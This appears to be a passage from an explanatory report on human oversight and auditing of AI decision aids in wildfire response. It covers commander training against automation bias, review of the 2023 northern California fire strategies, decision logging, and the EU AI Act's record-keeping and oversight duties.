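Training takes up time before an emergency rather than during it, but general instruction about AI may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of such instruction and still performed worse when the advice contained errors. Exercises in which the software sometimes gives wrong advice would let commanders practice catching mistakes, and an instructor could show them afterwards which ones they missed.

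The case for such exercises is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment began with 10 correct suggestions, so an exercise with an early error might have made them more careful. But neither that experiment nor the trial in Pakistan used errors to train people and then tested whether they improved. Too many errors could teach commanders to ignore the software. Instructors should therefore include correct warnings that commanders are tempted to dismiss, and tell commanders how often the real system is wrong.

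### Three questions before acting

UK fire commanders already learn a quick check that researchers developed for the commanders' own decisions, and it could also apply to advice from software. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey analyzed helmet-camera footage of UK commanders at 33 incidents. After assessing the situation, the commanders usually acted without visibly forming a plan. They may have recognized a familiar situation and known what to do, or planned without saying so.

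Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, then tested a set of "decision controls", three questions for commanders to ask themselves before acting:

1. Why am I doing this?
2. What do I expect to happen?
3. Are the benefits worth the risks?

The researchers gave some commanders about an hour of training with these questions and gave others an hour of standard training. They compared the groups in virtual reality, on a training ground and at a real fire in an empty building. In the table, the first number is for standard training and the second is for training in decision controls.

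| Average per commander | Virtual reality (46 commanders) | Training ground (10) | Real fire (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they anticipated how the incident would develop | 5.0 / 11.8* | 3.2 / 4.8 | 0.9 / 4.9* |
| Times they mentioned benefits and risks | 1.3 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 2.3* |
| Seconds to respond to an unexpected event | 5.7 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

*Statistically distinguishable difference.

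In all three settings, commanders who had learned the questions were more likely to state a plan before acting. The differences in response time could be due to chance, though too few commanders took part in the real fire to rule out a delay of about two seconds. The question about risk had the least consistent effect. Even with the new training, commanders mentioned goals far more often than they mentioned whether the benefits justified the danger.

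Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they have no evidence of better decisions or communication, although Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* credits the process with helping services make more effective decisions. Some of the change may have come from commanders saying aloud what they would otherwise only have thought. That could still be useful, because a crew that knows the plan can object to it.

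The UK's National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) now includes decision controls in its guidance for incident commanders as a rapid mental check between plan and action. NFCC's *Decision-making* extends them to control rooms. Nobody in the 2015 experiments received advice from software, but the three questions in the decision controls suit software recommendations well. A commander can use them to check which priorities a recommendation serves, what it is predicted to achieve, and whether the danger to the crew is acceptable. If the screen doesn't show enough information to answer them, the commander has a reason to seek another opinion when time allows.

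The questions are less useful against errors of omission, because a commander who receives no warning may not realize there is a decision to make. NFCC's guidance also tells commanders to keep monitoring the situation and their plan's progress. A commander could ask the lookout for a report every 15 minutes, whether or not the software has raised an alarm.

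## Reviewing decisions afterwards: the 2023 northern California fires and the EU AI Act

Thunderstorms that began on August 14, 2023, started fires across northwestern California, and managers on two neighboring national forests handled them differently. On each forest, they grouped the fires into a complex, a set of fires under one command. After a rainstorm in early September, managers of the SRF Lightning Complex, on the Six Rivers National Forest, deliberately lit more fire inside prepared lines. Managers of the Happy Camp Complex, on the Klamath National Forest, used a more traditional strategy. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Six Rivers Lightning Complex and Happy Camp Complex Large Fire Strategy 2023*, published in January 2026, covers both strategies in a video with a transcript and a discussion guide. The case shows how much of a decision others can reconstruct two years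 later, although no AI made these decisions.

### The decision to burn at Six Rivers

The SRF complex eventually included 27 lightning fires. According to the Colorado Forest Restoration Institute, which studied the strategy discussions there, the Pearch Fire was an immediate danger to the town of Orleans. Five others could have threatened the Yurok Reservation later if the weather had continued to warm and dry and a strong east wind had arrived. In late August, the first management team burned off vegetation along the edge of the Pearch Fire to protect Orleans and began building lines at a distance from the other five.

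A second team took over on September 2, as rain was weakening the fires. Crews in the area would usually have used the lull to put out whatever was still burning. Instead, on September 12, forest staff, the team and Tribal fire managers began burning the land between the main fires, using the improved lines to hold the flames. They wanted to contain the fires and return fire to land where it has cultural and ecological value. The complex eventually covered more than 41,000 acres, but crews had burned some of that on purpose, so its size is a poor measure of success.

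The team used fire behavior models, weather forecasts, historical data and the Forest Service's risk analytics to discuss how likely each strategy was to succeed and to explain the choice to crews. Some firefighters objected, so managers held extra meetings with hotshot superintendents, a few of whom later said they supported the plan.

### What the records preserve

Each day's incident action plan sets out the objectives in writing. The management team's plan for September 2 (Rocky Mountain CIMT1, 2023) lists the values at risk as human safety, private timberlands, communities, cultural resources, critical infrastructure and "associated improvements". If this is a ranking, it puts private timberlands above communities, which probably nobody intended. If it is unranked, a reviewer can't tell how much timber the team would have given up to protect a cultural site. The Incident Strategic Alignment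 Process produced a fuller discussion of values, but the Tribes were reluctant to rank theirs in large meetings.

The same plan calls for a "full suppression strategy" on all fires, as does the September 15 plan, three days after the burning began. By then, Rocky Mountain CIMT1 had added an instruction to use the milder conditions to increase containment. A reviewer who compared only the official strategy labels would find no change, although crews were now deliberately setting fires.

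The forecasts are harder to recover. The institute's account names the tools but gives no probability of success for either strategy, so readers can't check how strongly the analysis favored burning. Its researchers observed the work from September 1 to 6, before the burning began, and relied on interviews and documents for the rest. Outside partners told them that some decisions seemed to change after meetings and that managers did not always document why. If nobody wrote a reason down, later reviewers have to rely on participants' memories.

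### Learning reviews and blame

The 2026 review is a facilitated learning analysis, which collects accounts from people involved in an incident and draws lessons from them without assigning fault. BC Wildfire Service's *Facilitated Learning Analysis* (2025) is another, and it covers two events at a British Columbia fire complex in August 2023. Its team combined many interviews and added questions for readers to discuss with colleagues and supervisors.

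The reasons for leaving blame out of a review are mainly practical. Often only the person who made a mistake knows what they saw and why the decision looked safe. People who expect discipline or a lawsuit have good reason to stay silent, and the next crew may then repeat the mistake. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, because reviewers who have decided that a commander was careless may not ask why the commander's map was out of date.

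Critics can reply that people who lost homes deserve to know who was responsible, and that an agency reviewing itself has an interest in avoiding the question. The agency may also control who sees the review. Shuswap Passion, a website critical of the British Columbia fire service, reposted the service's analysis and says the service removed public access to it shortly after learning that it was under public scrutiny. The service may have had other reasons, but residents need access to a review to hold anyone to account with it.

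Reviews may also fail to produce the promised learning. After a 43-page analysis of a California fire in which six firefighters were injured, Wildfire Today asked whether reading about a distant event months or years later changes anyone's behavior. A video with a discussion guide may work better than a long report, but an agency would have to observe crews afterwards to find out.

Learning and accountability are easier to combine when different people are responsible for them. Agency staff can keep their interviews confidential while an independent body publishes findings about who knew what, as the NTSB did after East Palestine. Software records help because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. An agency can publish its software's recommendations without disclosing crew interviews, provided its contract with the developer allows that.

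### How staff use WFDSS

The main formal record of a large federal wildfire is the WFDSS decision and its rationale, which the agency administrator signs as a legal document. *Factors influencing wildfire management decisions after the 2009 US federal policy update* (Fillmore, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier studies, including one by Fillmore, of how staff use the system. Staff most often used it to document thinking they had already done, though its built-in tools also helped them check assumptions and examine alternatives.

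A rationale written after the decision can be accurate, but it may make the process look more orderly than it was, and it doesn't show whether the analysis influenced the choice. Recorded times can help show whether it did. If a commander ordered crews at 11 a.m. and an analyst ran the fire model at 2 p.m., the model's output can't have been a reason for the order, even if the rationale cites it.

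The written reasons also omit some of the factors behind a decision. Fillmore and his colleagues interviewed 33 people about 15 fires in 2021 and identified 150 factors in their decisions, far more than a readable rationale could include. Some factors are awkward to put in a legal document. Fillmore (2023) concludes in *Towards a Theory of Default Suppression* that managing a fire for its ecological benefits appears to be a riskier choice than suppressing it, partly because officials may lose credibility. An administrator who chose suppression to avoid losing credibility might record only the danger to homes.

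### A sound decision that ends badly

Even with a complete record, reviewers who know how the fire ended can be misled. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what people could have known when they made it. Suppose a team can burn off the land in front of a fire during mild weather, with a 5% chance that the burn will escape and destroy 20 homes. If the team waits, there is a 30% chance that a strong wind will drive the fire into a town and destroy 40 homes. Both plans are equally dangerous for crews.

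The expected loss is one home if the team burns (0.05 × 20) and 12 if it waits (0.30 × 40). Burning is also better for a cautious team, because the worst result is 20 homes lost rather than 40. The team burns, the fire escapes, and 20 families lose their homes. The decision was still sound if the forecast was reasonable, but anyone who sees only the damage will probably call it reckless.

A team that chose to wait would lose no homes 70% of the time, and perhaps nobody would review its decision in those cases. An agency that examines only disasters would therefore investigate some careful teams and overlook many lucky ones. Apland writes in *Insights into the History of Wildland Fire Accident Reporting* that US wildland fire services spent decades looking only at their worst disasters. The Lessons Learned Center now publishes mostly about less serious events.

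It would be the same mistake to judge the strategies at the two California complexes by their results. The state's *Happy Camp Complex* (2023) reports that the fires there destroyed nine structures and damaged two. Those totals don't show that the traditional strategy was worse, because the structures may have burned before the strategies diverged, and the two complexes contained different fires near different communities. The results at Six Rivers also can't show how likely the deliberate burn was to escape.

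Outcomes still give some evidence about forecasts. Suppose reviewers of the escaped burn start out 90% confident that the 5% forecast was right and think there is a 10% chance that the true risk was 30%. The escape should raise their probability for the higher risk from 10% to 40% (0.03 ÷ 0.075). That is a good reason to examine the forecast closely, but not to assume it was wrong.

Reviewers can reduce outcome bias by assessing the decision file before they learn the result. Researchers can also ask managers for their reasons before the result is known, as Fillmore and colleagues did by interviewing managers while their fires were still burning. An agency could ask for a short recorded explanation at each major change of strategy, which would give later reviewers a more reliable record than memory.

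### What to log when software advises

If software had recommended the burn at Six Rivers, a reviewer would need to know what it recommended and on what basis. The table shows a minimal log, with invented entries, for the earlier example of the five empty homes.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and model version | Wind reading from 1:40 p.m.; five empty homes worth $1 million; version 3.2 |
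| Forecast | Direct attack: 10% chance of losing the homes, 1.2% chance of a firefighter's death. Falling back: 30% and 0.2% |
| Weights and risk limits | $30 million on a firefighter's life; no plan with more than a 2% chance of a death |
| Options shown | Direct attack; falling back (recommended) |
| Human choice and reason | Commander attacks at 2:05 p.m. because crews have found a safety zone that is not on the map |

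The log has to keep the inputs as they were at the time of the decision. If someone later corrects a wind reading and overwrites the old value, a reviewer will blame the commander for ignoring a wind that nobody had reported. Each version of the data and model should also have its own identifier, so that reviewers can replay a recommendation with the versions that produced it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends such identifiers for training data.

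Language models require more care because they may have no explicit setting for the relative weight of a missed emergency. The log should include the full prompt and answer, as well as the reasoning setting, which can change that weight. An auditor could then try to estimate the weight from the model's choices on test cases, but only if the agency or developer has kept the old model available.

The commander's reason matters because logs that cover only the software can't show whether anyone exercised judgment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but miss failures in how people divide responsibility, delegate tasks and oversee the system.

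Commanders who have no time to write reasons during an emergency could often record a ten-second voice note instead, and software can save everything else automatically. A harder problem is that people may record whatever would sound best in court. Rules on who can use the notes and for what purpose would help, but they can't guarantee honesty.

### Separating the forecast, the priorities and the choice

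With such a log, a reviewer can repeat the calculation using the forecast the evidence supported and the weights the agency had approved. In the five-home example, direct attack has the lower expected loss when the extra risk of a death, multiplied by the weight on a life, is less than $0.2 million. The next table applies this test to five similar fires. The evidence for each fire includes everything the commander or the software could have known at the time. Falling back always carries a 0.2% risk of a death.

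| Fire | Risk of a death in direct attack: logged / supported by evidence | Weight on a life: logged / approved | Advice given | Corrected advice | Commander's choice | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7% / 1.2% | $30 million / $30 million | Attack | Fall back | Attack | Forecast error |
| B | 1.2% / 1.2% | $10 million / $30 million | Attack | Fall back | Attack | Wrong priorities |
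| C | 1.2% / 1.2% | $30 million / $30 million | Fall back | Fall back | Attack | Departure from sound advice |
| D | 1.2% / 0.7% | $30 million / $30 million | Fall back | Attack | Attack | Commander corrected a forecast error |
| E | 0.7% / 1.2% | $50 million / $30 million | Fall back | Fall back | Fall back | Two errors canceled out |

At fire A, the software used an old wind reading, so the agency should fix its weather feed. At fire B, the forecast was right but someone had set the wrong weight. In both cases, the commander also followed bad advice. Whether that was automation bias depends on whether the commander had the time and information to catch the error.

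Counting only how often commanders overrule the software makes fires C and D look identical. At fire D, the commander was right to overrule it because they knew about a safety zone that reduced the danger. At fire C, the commander's reason might show that they valued the homes more than the agency did. The agency could then discuss the disagreement with the commander instead of treating it as carelessness.

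Fire E shows why agencies should also audit incidents that went well. The software underestimated the danger, but it also put too much weight on a life, and the two errors happened to offset each other. If the agency corrected only the weight, the software would recommend attacking the next similar fire, and the crew would face more danger than the agency had agreed to accept.

US wildfire agencies could not yet complete this table, because they have not approved a weight for a life. A reviewer of the Six Rivers decision could check a forecast if someone had saved it, and could ask why crews objected. But unless the agencies had stated how they weigh timber, towns, cultural sites and danger to crews against each other, the reviewer could not say whether the plan matched their priorities. Public rules make decisions easier to review. Researchers were able to replay California's fire rankings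 because the state had published the points for each criterion and managers' status forms had survived.

### Testing probabilities over many fires

A reviewer can check a weight after one incident by comparing two written numbers, but checking a probability takes many incidents, because a single result can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If software gives a fire a 10% chance of crossing a line, the forecast may have been right even if the fire crosses, since about one in ten fires with that forecast should cross, and it may have been wrong even if the fire doesn't.

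Ten such fires are too few to check the software's estimate reliably. If each has a true 10% chance of crossing, there is about a 26% probability that at least two will cross, which would be at least twice the predicted rate. With 200 fires, the expected number is 20, and the actual number should fall between about 12 and 28 roughly 95% of the time. If 40 cross, the software is almost certainly underestimating the danger.

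This calculation assumes that the fires are independent. The fires at Six Rivers shared the same rain, so a forecast that missed it could have been wrong about all of them. Two hundred forecasts from one stormy week may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests. An auditor should include forecasts from different seasons and regions, and look separately at the rare cases where a mistake could kill a crew.

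The commander's response also changes the result. If a warning leads the commander to send three more crews and the line holds, the warning may still have been correct. The log should therefore record which action each forecast assumed, so that auditors can compare the forecast with fires where people took that action. Good calibration is not enough either. If one fire in ten crosses its line, software that gives every fire a 10% chance of crossing will be perfectly calibrated but will not help commanders decide which line needs more crews.

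### Emergency tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to keep logs, among other duties. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include, under point 5(d), evaluating or classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting priorities for dispatching them, and triaging emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this entry to wildfires and other emergencies.

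| What the AI system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts a wildfire's course and clearly recommends where to allocate staff | High-risk |
| Automatically triggers the dispatch of responders to a wildfire | High-risk |
| Prioritizes emergency department patients without making a clinical assessment | High-risk |
| Models wildfire spread with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
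| Simulates fires for training | Outside point 5(d) |
| Interprets weather risks before a probable emergency to help people decide where to place crews | Covered by point 5(d), but exempt as preparatory |
| Shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking them | Covered by point 5(d), but exempt as factual and preparatory |

Whether the Act covers a wildfire strategy tool therefore depends on what the tool recommends. A model that assigns hotshot crews to fires would probably be high-risk if an agency used it in Europe, even if a person approved every assignment, because the European Commission says human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A fire-spread map would usually fall outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that recommends attacking a fire directly but does not allocate crews, because the choice of strategy affects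 how many crews the fire needs.

Distinguishing forecasts from recommendations is sensible, since a recommendation is easier to follow without checking. But the distinction may give developers a reason to relabel recommendations as forecasts. A map that marks one ridge in green and the others in red can influence crews almost as strongly as an instruction, and it may carry over past managers' priorities. The draft does limit one way around the rules by treating connected AI components as a single system when their combined output materially influences a decision.

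These classifications are not final. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### What the Act requires, and when

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act gives a detailed list of minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The appliedAI Institute explains that the log contents for other systems should follow from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A developer of dispatch software could therefore argue that its logs comply even if they omit the weights or the commander's reason.

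Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. Six months would be too short for a review like California's, which appeared more than two years after the fires. A fire service that expects to learn from its decisions should keep the logs at least until every review and lawsuit has ended.

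The Act also covers automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as most decision aids do.

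Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since physicians trained to check AI critically still performed worse when its advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act's awareness duty for concentrating on developers and not adequately addressing how design and working conditions cause the bias. The paper also finds the duty hard to enforce. An inspector can more easily check whether the manual contains a warning than whether a commander remembers it during a busy incident. A fire service could supply better evidence by testing how its commanders respond to deliberately wrong advice.

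These duties do not yet apply to emergency tools. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, and it took effect in July 2026.

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency dispatch and triage | December 2, 2027 |
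| High-risk AI in regulated products, including some medical devices used for triage | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to fire services, which are usually public. If a service began using dispatch software in November 2027 and kept it unchanged, the logging and oversight duties would not apply until August 2030. The amendment attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which developers needed to know exactly how to comply. Until the duties apply, a service that wants an auditable system has to ask for one in its contract.

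### What US wildfire rules require

The AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so it does not govern how the Forest Service uses its dashboard in California. Congress has not passed a comparable general law. US federal wildfire rules focus on the WFDSS decision, which the agency administrator signs whether the analysis came from AI, a spreadsheet or an experienced analyst.

This approach makes it clear who is responsible, and it covers tools that the EU's definition of AI might miss. Interior also keeps its wildfire incident records permanently, compared with the EU's six months. But a signed rationale doesn't necessarily preserve the forecast, weights and options that the administrator saw. Agencies could add those to the WFDSS decision without a new law, starting with software that recommends where to send crews.
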